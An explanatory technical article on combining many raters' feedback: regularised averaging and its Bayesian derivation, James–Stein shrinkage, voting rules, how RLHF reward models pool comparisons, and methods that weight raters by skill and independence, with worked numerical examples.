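# Pooling feedback from many people: regularised averaging and more sophisticated aggregation

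## Whose feedback is pooled, and what the pool is for

Pooling feedback means combining many people's ratings, votes or comparisons of the same thing into one result. Survey organisations do it to measure public opinion, online shops to rate products, and AI companies to train language models on human judgements. Asking everybody costs too much, so the result usually rests on a small group of raters. The simplest serious method, regularised averaging, takes the share of raters who gave each answer and averages it, using fixed weights, with the share expected before anyone was asked (the prior). More elaborate methods also use who gave which answer, how strongly, and how raters relate to one another. Whether they are worth the extra effort depends a lot on what the result is for.

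Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked crowdworkers in Thailand how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations at gatherings such as Songkran, the Thai new year. Answers run from −5 (very uncomfortable) to +5 (very comfortable), and twenty of the raters supply the answers to combine. If, hypothetically, ten answered −4 and ten answered +4, the average would be 0, "neutral", which nobody chose.

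A result of 0 would still be fine for some purposes. If twenty people estimate one quantity and each is a bit off, their errors partly cancel, and the average is closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. Most methods for combining crowdworkers' answers assume something like this, a true label with noise around it. That assumption doesn't fit the raters' answers about comfort at Songkran, because there is no single true level of comfort.

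Someone might instead want to know what share of all Thais would give each of the eleven answers (the population's opinion distribution), which is the task Kagrecha and colleagues set. For that purpose, 0 is badly misleading, and the two clumps are the result that matters.

Or someone has a decision to make, for example whether a chatbot that gives advice on family dinners should encourage people to bring up politics. Knowing the distribution perfectly doesn't settle that. If half the population would welcome it and half would hate it, the decision-maker still has to choose between following a majority, protecting the people who mind most, or giving different users different advice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on research about both voting to find out what is true and voting to make a collective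 choice.

### What raters are there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers to the question of why raters' judgements should count when a company uses them to shape a language model.

On the *extension* model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A rater should answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with an answer have no reason not to overrule it. On the *evidence* model, raters know something the designers don't, such as a fact or what a community believes, and the designers would be irrational to ignore it. On the *authority* model, raters count because they represent the wider population, a bit like a small legislature. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if it is not evidence of anything.

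These roles call for quite different pipelines. The table follows Coyne's recommendations, with evidence split by what it is evidence about.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the answers | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | Treat it as noise; a yes-or-no majority usually suffices |
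| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | Treat it mostly as error; a majority usually suffices |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither check fits | Keep the shares, since they are the thing to estimate |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Open: majority rule is the usual default, but it needs a moral argument |

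All three appear in practice. Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work as extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a 2022 project on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret those two words for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which looks like pooling as evidence. Coyne counts "jury learning", also from 2022, as authority. This method models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportion.

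Problems arise when a pipeline mixes incompatible roles for raters. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive but drops raters who disagree with its own staff, it discards part of what it was trying to measure. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion is one way minority views vanish from a trained model, because a step borrowed from the extension model removes the minority's informative answers as noise. The proposed remedy is to assign different kinds of questions to different raters. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge can judge whether a dosage is right, a representative sample can report whether quoting offensive song lyrics offends people, and raters with authority can decide politically controversial questions.

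Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though it hires and instructs them, because organisations do create bodies at arm's length from themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. That seems right, but the conditions are demanding. The raters have to be a representative sample, and the company has to accept being bound by them, which Coyne concedes it seldom does explicitly. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have mostly recruited raters through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which do not provide random samples of the public. For now, most raters probably lack this authority, though some reformers want them to have it.

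According to the review of earlier research in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), disagreement among raters can come from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or a real difference in values, as well as carelessness. *Hidden Consensus* also cites a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that the demographic mix of raters, the way their disagreements are handled and the rating scale can each change how the trained model behaves.

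### How a language model learns from pooled comparisons

Much of the recent interest in pooling comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages that come after a language model is first trained on large amounts of text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions.

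In comparison feedback, raters see a prompt and two responses and mark which they prefer, often on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss.

**Reward model.** Next, developers train a second model to score responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B to be

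P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

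Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer A. The best fit then predicts 60%, and A's lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether the raters form two camps that would never change their minds or every rater is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as treating raters as interchangeable, so that conflicting answers become noisy readings of one shared judgement. This does little harm where people largely agree, but where they don't, fitting the reward model also decides between them, and that decision can go unnoticed.

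**Training with a KL penalty.** Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, while charging it for drifting away from the model it started as. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, they maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. If training reached the exact optimum, each response's probability would be proportional to its probability under π₀ multiplied by e^(r/β).

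To continue the example, suppose A and B are the only possible responses and start out equally likely. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, so a modest majority becomes near-uniform behaviour even with no mistake in the data. Halpern and colleagues also warn that when the push towards high rewards is strong, small differences in the reward model's scores move a lot of probability.

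Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. They solve the same optimisation problem, so the question of whose preferences prevail is unchanged.

### What "regularisation" refers to

The word "regularisation" has come to cover three operations here, and they are easy to mix up.

Regularised averaging adjusts the estimate of what people think by pulling the raters' answers towards a prior. This corrects for luck, which can make a handful of answers lopsided.

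In a neural network, regularisation typically means penalising large weights (the network's adjustable numbers) or using a similar method to stop the network from memorising its training examples. Kagrecha and colleagues use standard regularisation for the network they compare with regularised averaging. Lambert notes that most reward models are trained with only the basic loss and no added regularisation, although developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

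Reward models are imperfect, and a language model optimised too hard for a high score can produce repetition or nonsense. The KL penalty limits that damage by constraining what the trained system does, but it does not improve the estimate of what raters want. A reward model fitted to twenty unrepresentative people is just as wrong at every value of β. The reference model is also not a prior in the sense above, because it is a language model with its own tendencies and not a forecast of anyone's answers.

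### Sampling error, and the loss that stays

Sampling error comes from asking only a few raters instead of the whole population. If 60% of a population would say yes, the share among 20 randomly chosen raters typically differs from that by about 11 percentage points. With 200 raters the difference is typically about 3.5 points, and with 2,000 about 1. A better way of combining answers can reduce this error without adding raters, which is the purpose of both regularised averaging and more sophisticated methods.

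That depends heavily on the people being randomly chosen. Kagrecha and colleagues knew only that their crowdworkers came from Thailand and were proficient in Thai. Hiring more people through the same channel would bring the result closer to the views of Thai crowdworkers, who may not resemble other Thais. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with the people an AI system will affect, and drawing on work on citizens' assemblies and stratified sampling to choose a group that represents them.

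Other losses remain even with perfect sampling. One source is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many preferences into one ranking or choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

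- **Borda count**, which awards points by position, puts C first with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here C, and passes its votes on. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** looks at head-to-head majorities. These run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the rule drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first.

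So each option wins under one of three respectable rules. All three results would be the same with 23 million voters instead of 23, in the same proportions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of merging rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, therefore treats the choice of method as a value judgement.

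RLHF has a rule of this kind built in. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues consider, even a Bradley–Terry model fitted with unlimited comparisons and free to assign any scores ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are roughly how often each response wins against the others. Theorists measure how much welfare a rule can lose by its distortion, which compares the best achievable average utility with what the rule delivers in the worst case.

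The form of the feedback can also permanently lose information. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine a population rating two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic management. If people can only approve or disapprove, both policies might get 60% approval. On a finer scale, the abortion ratings could cluster at the two ends while the traffic ratings cluster near the middle. Asking ten million more people to approve or disapprove would confirm the 60% without revealing this difference.

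Some answers may not be preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of behavioural research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. A big enough pool would cancel out such answers if they were random, but in two RLHF datasets the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filter also changes who is in the pool, so the reversals don't prove that the remaining answers are closer to what people really want, but they do make it hard to assume that more raters of the same kind would have fixed the problem.

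## Regularised averaging

Take a question with ordered answers, such as −5 to +5, and a group of K raters. For each point y on the scale, regularised averaging predicts the share of the population that would answer y or lower:

predicted share = γ × prior share + (1 − γ) × observed share.

The observed share is the fraction of the K raters who answered y or lower. The prior share is the matching fraction in the prior, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the prior counts. The result depends only on the raters' answers when γ = 0 and only on the prior when γ = 1.

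The predicted share for a single answer is the "y or lower" share for that answer minus the one for the next answer down. Mixing the shares of single answers directly gives the same prediction, so the "y or lower" form matters only for scoring. If the possible answers are −1, 0 and +1, and the whole population would answer +1, a forecast of 99% for 0 is less wrong than a forecast of 99% for −1. But standard log loss depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so if both forecasts leave 0.5% for +1, they score the same. Kagrecha and colleagues therefore apply log loss to the cumulative shares, which penalises the forecast of −1 more.

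For the prior, they average the answers of a separate group of nineteen raters across all 1,020 questions in their dataset, so every question gets the same prior. To choose γ, they try 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 for each K, and keep the value that best predicts the separate group's answers. Most projects can't afford a second group of raters on every question, but past surveys or a batch of pilot questions could probably be used instead.

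### Deriving the best γ

We can also work out what γ should be. If we fix one point on the scale, each answer at or below it counts as a yes, and every other answer counts as a no. The population's true share of yeses, p, varies from question to question with mean m and variance τ², and the prior share is m.

Write x for the observed share among K randomly chosen raters. On average x equals p, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which is about training AI judges to predict how human preferences divide, gives its variance as p(1 − p)/K. Averaging p(1 − p) over questions gives s², the typical variance of one rater's answer within a question. The prediction misses by

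γ(m − p) + (1 − γ)(x − p).

The γ(m − p) part is bias: the method pulls every question towards the typical one. The (1 − γ)(x − p) part is luck in who happened to answer. The two are uncorrelated, because x − p averages to zero whatever p is, so the mean squared error over many questions is

γ²τ² + (1 − γ)²s²/K.

Raising γ increases the bias term and shrinks the luck term. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means γτ² = (1 − γ)s²/K, and therefore

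γ = s² / (s² + Kτ²).

Putting this back into the expression for the error leaves just γτ².

The prior's weight, γ, should be smaller when more people rate a question and when the true share varies more between questions. If all questions had the same true share, τ² would be 0 and γ would be 1, so the ratings would not affect the estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose the mean share is 0.6 and τ² = 0.04, so that true shares typically lie about 20 percentage points from 60%. For yes-or-no answers, these two values determine s², which is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.20. Then γ = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04K) = 5/(5 + K).

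| Raters (K) | γ | Mean squared error, plain average | Mean squared error, regularised | Typical error in percentage points, plain and regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 20 and 14 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 10 and 9 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 4.6 and 4.5 |

The regularised error simplifies to 0.20/(K + 5), so the prior has the same effect here as adding five raters to a plain average, whatever the size of the group. It halves the error for a group of five but reduces it by only 5% for a group of 95.

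A badly chosen γ can increase the error by more than the prior ever reduces it. Tuning γ to 0.5 on groups of five and then keeping it for a group of 95 gives an error of about 0.0105, five times that of the plain average. But a slightly wrong γ adds little error. With twenty raters, using 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2 raises the error only from 0.0080 to 0.0085, so the steps of 0.1 that Kagrecha and colleagues used are probably small enough.

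We can estimate τ² without knowing any true shares. Observed shares vary across questions partly because the questions differ and partly by luck, so their variance should be about τ² + s²/K. If shares from groups of twenty have a variance of 0.05, and luck accounts for 0.01 of it, τ² is about 0.04.

### The prior as imaginary raters

Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula by a different route. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of p and updates it on the answers. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. After some yeses and noes it becomes another Beta distribution with parameters a + yeses and b + noes, and its mean is

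(a + yeses) / (a + b + K).

With α = a + b, this mean is a weighted average of the prior mean a/α, with weight α/(α + K), and the observed share, with weight K/(α + K). It is therefore regularised averaging with γ = α/(α + K).

The worked example corresponds to a = 3 and b = 2, which gives a distribution with mean 0.6 and variance 0.04. It is as if five people had answered before the survey began, three yes and two no. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a statistics text, interprets a broad family of priors this way, as the average of a certain number of past observations.

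With more than two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, extended the result to entire distributions using a generalisation called the Dirichlet process. Under that prior, the estimate of the cumulative shares that minimises expected squared error is a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed shares. With n observations, the prior guess gets weight α/(α + n) and the observed shares get the rest. Ferguson suggested interpreting α as the strength of one's faith in the prior guess, measured in observations. The same estimate also minimises expected log loss on the cumulative shares, so it suits the scoring rule of Kagrecha and colleagues too.

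The Dirichlet form also justifies using one γ for the whole scale, because it makes the ratio s²/τ² equal to α at every point. With real questions the ratio might be different at −4 and at 0, in which case each point would have its own best γ and a single γ would be a compromise.

Sariev and Savov (2023), in *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences*, describe a known theorem that gives the converse. If someone treats the order of the answers as irrelevant and always predicts by mixing prior and observed shares, in proportions that depend only on the number of answers, then the prior must be a Dirichlet process and γ must follow the α/(α + K) curve. So people who use regularised averaging act as though they held this prior. When researchers tune γ separately for each K, the tuned values need not follow such a curve, and plotting them against it would be an easy way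 to check whether the prior fits.

The Dirichlet prior has a known drawback: it gives zero probability to unanimity. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), critics raised this objection to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic, which has the same feature. In the worked example, if all twenty raters say yes, the prediction is 23/25, or 92%, which seems too cautious for a question on which everyone might agree. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers showed how to fix this with priors that reserve some probability for cases where certain answers never occur. Reserving 10% for "everyone says yes" would raise the prediction after twenty yeses to about 99%. The disadvantage is that the prediction is no longer a fixed mixture, because it also depends on how many different answers have appeared.

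### James–Stein shrinkage

Pulling estimates towards a common value can also help when nobody believes in the prior. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, sets out a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of three or more unknown quantities, with normally distributed errors of the same known size. Shrinking all the measurements towards any fixed point, by an amount that depends on their spread, gives a smaller expected total squared error than taking them at face value, whatever the true values are. If the measurements are shrunk towards their own average instead, the theorem holds only for four or more quantities.

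This is regularised averaging with the unknown parts estimated from the data. The target serves as m, and the spread of the measurements is used to estimate how large τ² is compared with the noise. Estimating the amount of shrinkage adds little error. With ten quantities that vary as much as the noise does (as with groups of five in the worked example), the chapter's formula gives an error only 20% higher than if τ² were known. With 1,000 questions, the error would be 0.2% higher by the same formula.

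Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried shrinkage on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 attempts at bat in 1970 to predict the rest of the season. Each player is like a survey question, and each attempt is like one rater's yes or no. From the data, they estimated a weight of 0.79 for the average of all the players, and shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale they used.

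Questions with different numbers of raters need different values of γ. Efron and Morris show this with rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, but its figure was so imprecise that their method put a weight of 0.88 on the overall average and moved it to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate, at 21% with much better data, moved only to 19%. Online shops have the same problem when they rank a product with three perfect reviews against one with hundreds of good ones.

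The James–Stein guarantee applies to the total error, so the estimate for a quantity unlike the others can get worse. In a simulation in the textbook chapter, shrinkage improved nine of ten estimates, but the tenth, whose true value was far from the rest, had nearly twice the error (2.04 against 1.08). One remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. Efron and Morris calculate that one such cap keeps 80% of the reduction in total error while lowering the largest possible expected error for any one baseball player from 4.60 to 1.52. The cap improved the forecast for Roberto Clemente, who really was exceptionally good, but worsened the forecast with the largest error, which was for Thurman Munson, who had simply started the season badly.

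### When nothing can beat it

Given the same answers, no other method can have a lower expected error if three conditions hold:

- The raters are interchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference which of them gave which answer.
- Nobody knows anything else about the question, such as its topic or how people answered a similar one.
- True opinion distributions vary from question to question as a Dirichlet prior with the chosen mean and strength describes.

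Bruno de Finetti showed that interchangeable raters behave like random draws from some unknown distribution. As *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains, the best prediction then depends only on how many raters gave each answer. A more sophisticated method could therefore do better only by using a better prior.

However, a better prior can matter a lot. Suppose the true share of yeses is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and five raters answer. The mean is still 0.6, but now τ² = 0.09 and s² = 0.15, so the best γ is 0.25 and the mean squared error is 0.0225. Someone who knew that only two values were possible could do better with the same five answers. After three yeses, regularised averaging predicts 60%, while the ideal prediction is 51%. After four yeses, the two predictions are 75% and 85%. The ideal rule's mean squared error is about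 0.015, a third lower than that of regularised averaging, which is the best rule only among fixed mixtures.

### What it ignores

The interchangeability condition is usually false, as is the condition that nobody knows anything else about the question. Regularised averaging leaves out several kinds of information that a project often has.

Regularised averaging doesn't account for who answered. If a sample has too many students, their answers still get full weight, and the prior corrects for this only by chance.

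Regularised averaging also ignores raters' histories and gives every rater equal weight. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that some raters are harsher than others, so a score of 0 from someone who usually gives −4 is a better sign than a 0 from someone generous. Raters also differ in consistency. When the same question came up twice, the average rater in the Thai dataset changed their answer by 1.54 points on the eleven-point scale, but the most consistent changed by only 0.45 on average and the least consistent by 4.18.

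Links between raters make the group less informative than it looks. Twenty raters in ten pairs who always agree carry only as much information as ten independent raters. In the worked example the best γ would then be 1/3, but the formula with K = 20 gives 0.2. Tuning γ on past questions from the same kind of group would correct the overall weight, but agreement between linked raters would still count as much as agreement between independent ones.

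Finally, regularised averaging ignores how points on the scale relate to each other. To predict the share at or below 0, it uses only whether each answer was at or below 0, so a −1 and a −5 count the same. This is Kagrecha and colleagues' main argument for methods that use the full answers, since regularised averaging discards more information when the scale is finer. It discards none at this step when answers are yes or no, and in their experiment a learned aggregator hardly improved on regularised averaging for such answers.

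A simple fix would be to let an answer of +4 also count a little towards +3 and +5. Sariev and Savov study such rules and find that, on an ordinary rating scale, the rule must divide the scale into separate blocks and spread each answer over its own block in the prior's proportions if the order in which answers arrive is not to matter. With a block for +3 to +5, an answer of +4 would raise all three, but no number of raters could correct the prior's estimate of how people divide between them.

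### A polarised question

Suppose most past questions were about topics like traffic management, where answers cluster in the middle, and the next one is about abortion. For simplicity, we assume that the scale has five points, half the population chooses each extreme, and γ is still 5/(5 + K). The predictions in the table are averages over many groups of raters.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
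| Prior | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| True opinion distribution | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Prediction with 5 raters | 27.5% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Prediction with 20 raters | 41% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 41% |
| Prediction with 95 raters | 47.75% | 1% | 2.5% | 1% | 47.75% |

With twenty raters, the method assigns 18% of the population to the middle three answers, which nobody would choose. A plain average would correctly assign 0%, since none of the raters would choose them.

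The damage is smaller than the table might suggest when measured by the squared error of the cumulative shares. With twenty raters, regularised averaging has a mean squared error of about 0.0133 on this question, against 0.0125 for the plain average. With five raters, its error is slightly lower than the plain average's, at 0.046 against 0.050, because a group of five is so easily lopsided that even a misleading prior makes the estimate less variable.

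The more serious problem is probably that the errors are all in the same direction. Sampling error partly cancels out over many polarised questions, but the pull towards the middle doesn't, so a series of surveys using this prior would keep understating how divided people are. Anyone using the forecasts to decide which topics need careful handling would miss some of those topics.

Tuning γ helps only partly. If past questions include many divisive ones, τ² is larger and the best γ is smaller, but a single γ can't be large for questions about traffic and small for questions about abortion. Capping the shift at one standard error, in the spirit of Efron and Morris, would change almost nothing here, because with twenty raters the largest shift in a cumulative share is 9 percentage points and the standard error is 11.

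Changing the prior would help more. The textbook chapter on James–Stein shrinkage describes pulling estimates towards a value predicted from known characteristics, for example, predicting kidney function from a patient's age. Surveys could use one prior for contested moral issues and another for public services. Someone would have to classify each question before seeing the answers, and a wrong classification would bring the problem back.

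Another option is a prior that includes how opinions tend to vary. *Undertone* (2026), a method for predicting one person's taste in images from about ten ratings, learns from other people's ratings which differences in taste tend to occur together. A new person's ratings then shift the prediction mainly along those patterns. The same idea might work for whole populations. If past questions with many answers at −2 also tended to have many at +2, a few answers at either end could shift the forecast towards a divided population. Learning such patterns would require past questions, some of them polarised, each with enough raters to show how opinion is distributed.

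## Weighting raters by skill and independence

When raters are estimating something with a right answer, such as how many people attended a march, regularised averaging wastes information by giving them all the same weight. Some raters are more accurate than others, and some err in the same direction, perhaps because they follow the same news channel. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2024) gives both as reasons for unequal weights.

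When raters' errors are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance. For example, suppose one rater's errors have variance 1 and another's have variance 4. A plain average of the two has an expected squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the 1 from using the more accurate rater alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the error to 0.8.

### Deriving the best weights

Assume that each rater's errors average zero over many questions. The covariance matrix Σ has a row and a column for each rater. The entry for a pair of raters is the average product of their errors, which is large if they tend to miss in the same direction, and the diagonal holds each rater's own error variance. If the weights w add up to one, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

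wᵀΣw.

Now consider moving a little weight from one rater to another. This lowers the error if the rater who gains weight has errors that overlap less with the error of the combined estimate. At the best weights no such move helps, so every rater's errors must have the same covariance with the combined error. In symbols, Σw = λ1, where 1 is a column of ones and λ is a number. Solving for w gives

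w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

To get the weights, we invert the matrix, add up each row of the inverse, and divide each row's sum by the total of all the sums. The expected squared error is one over that total. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger groups in 1974.

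For example, suppose three raters each have an error variance of 1. A and B share a source and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while C's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The rows of the inverse covariance matrix sum to 1/1.9, or 0.526, each for A and B, and to 1 for C, for a total of 2.053.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
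| Leaving B out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Best weights | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.487 | 0.487 |

Adding B to a group of A and C makes the estimate worse with equal weights and slightly better with the best weights. Three independent raters would give a total of 3, so A, B and C together are equivalent to about 2.05 independent raters.

Regularised averaging can also use these weights. If true answers vary around a prior mean with variance τ², and T = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1, the prior should get a weight of 1/(1 + τ²T), and the raters share the remaining weight in the proportions above. For K raters whose errors are uncorrelated and have variance s², T is K/s², and the prior's weight is s²/(s² + Kτ²), the same γ as earlier.

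The best weights can sometimes be negative. If the errors of the two earlier raters, with variances 1 and 4, have a correlation of 0.9, the less accurate rater's errors are mostly a magnified copy of the other's, and subtracting some of them cancels what the two share. The best weights are then 1.57 and −0.57, with an error variance of 0.54. But if the real correlation is only 0.5, these weights give an error variance of 1.98, compared with 1.75 for equal weights and 1 for the better rater alone. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes this instability and two common precautions: forbidding negative weights, and shrinking the estimates, which biases the weights towards equality.

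### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Calculating Σ directly would require the right answers to many past questions, and often nobody has them. But agreement between raters can be enough.

Suppose that raters A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, that they make mistakes independently, and that each is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. Let c be twice a rater's accuracy, minus one, so that coin-flipping gives 0, 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two raters, the product of their c's equals twice their rate of agreement, minus one. If A and B agree on 52% of questions, and C agrees with each of them on 58%, the product is 0.04 for A and B and 0.16 for each pair that includes C. If all three raters do better than chance, the only solution is 60% accuracy for A and B and 90% for C.

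Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for compiling patient records. Their model gives each rater a table of error rates, showing the chance of each answer for each true value. It can therefore represent a doctor who often mistakes mild cases for moderate ones but never misses a severe one. They fitted the model using expectation maximisation (EM), which typically starts from something like majority votes and alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the equations.

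1. **Expectation.** For each question, calculate the probability of each possible true answer. It is proportional to how common that answer is overall, multiplied by the chance that each rater would respond as they did if it were true.
2. **Maximisation.** Treat these probabilities as fractional right answers, and use them to recalculate the error tables and how common each answer is.

If A and B answer yes, C answers no, and yes and no were equally likely before the votes, the odds of yes are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25. The probability of yes is therefore 20%, even though the majority voted for it.

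Weighting raters by skill can help a lot when a true answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which three, five or seven artificial raters labelled each item. The Dawid–Skene method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. Weighting each rater by a single reliability score barely improved on majority vote, and with three raters it didn't improve on it at all. The Dawid–Skene advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when no raters were adversarial, but 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that a single score can't represent.

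Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied a related technique to training simulated robots from comparisons. They weighted raters by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the raters' choices, which is roughly the main pattern of agreement among them. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. Robots trained on the weighted choices usually did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when error rates varied widely between raters.

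These methods depend on the raters being independent. Suppose that A and B are still 60% accurate, but they now look up answers on the same website and agree 90% of the time. C still agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. Solving the same three equations gives an accuracy of 95% for A and B and 59% for C, so C, the only reliable rater, is estimated to be the worst.

### Predict-each-worker

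Predict-each-worker, a 2024 method by Kagrecha and colleagues, accounts for accuracy and shared errors together. It works with numerical answers and needs a group of raters with a history of answering the same questions.

For each rater, a model learns to predict that rater's answer from everybody else's answers to the same question. The method then uses two properties of the model. One is ℓ, the expected squared error of its predictions. The other is its sensitivities, meaning how far the prediction moves when another rater's answer moves by one unit. The rater's weight is

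v × (1 − sum of sensitivities) / ℓ,

where v is the variance of the true answers across questions.

Kagrecha and colleagues explain the formula with two principles. All else equal, a more predictable rater should get more weight, because skilled raters tend to be more predictable. But a rater whose answers closely track someone else's should get less, because they add less new information. The table applies the formula with v = 1 to the earlier example, in which A and B had a correlation of 0.9.

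| Rater | Sum of sensitivities | Prediction error (ℓ) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.967 | 0.193 | 0.172 |
| B | 0.967 | 0.193 | 0.172 |
| C | 0.513 | 1.487 | 0.328 |

A is much easier to predict than C, mainly because B's answers are available. The sum of sensitivities corrects for this, so C gets nearly twice A's weight, exactly as in the direct calculation. The weights add up to 0.67, and the prior mean gets the remaining 0.33.

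The match follows from the structure of the inverse covariance matrix, in which each diagonal entry is 1/ℓ and each other entry is minus a sensitivity divided by ℓ. Each row therefore adds up to (1 − sum of sensitivities)/ℓ. The method uses the covariance of the raters' answers rather than their errors, so it doesn't need the right answers, but it assumes that errors are unrelated to the truth.

Kagrecha and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, as the number of past questions grows, the estimate converges to the best one possible for someone who knew every rater's accuracy and all the correlations. When data is scarce, they blend the learned weights with equal weights. In their simulation with ten raters, the two sets of weights count equally after 75 past questions.

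EM can achieve the same accuracy in principle, but it takes too much computation when the relationships between raters are complicated. Predict-each-worker can use a neural network for its predictions, so it could learn that a rater is reliable only on certain topics, or estimate a new rater's weight from their background.

### The 2024 simulation

Kagrecha and colleagues tested the method on simulated Gaussian data. Each rater's error was a different mixture of 1,000 hidden influences, and the largest influence accounted for about half of the error variance on average. The typical error variance was about 2, twice the variance of the true answers.

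About 20 raters, weighted by their known accuracies and correlations, were as accurate as a plain average over 100 raters. With weights based on known accuracies alone, it took about 70. The rater advantage (the number of raters one method needs divided by the number another needs for the same accuracy) was therefore about 5 with both and about 1.4 with accuracies alone. Knowing the correlations probably helped so much because any hidden influence was as likely to push a rater's rating up as down, so well-chosen weights could cancel the largest shared errors. Weights would cancel less of the shared error in a group of people who all lean the same way.

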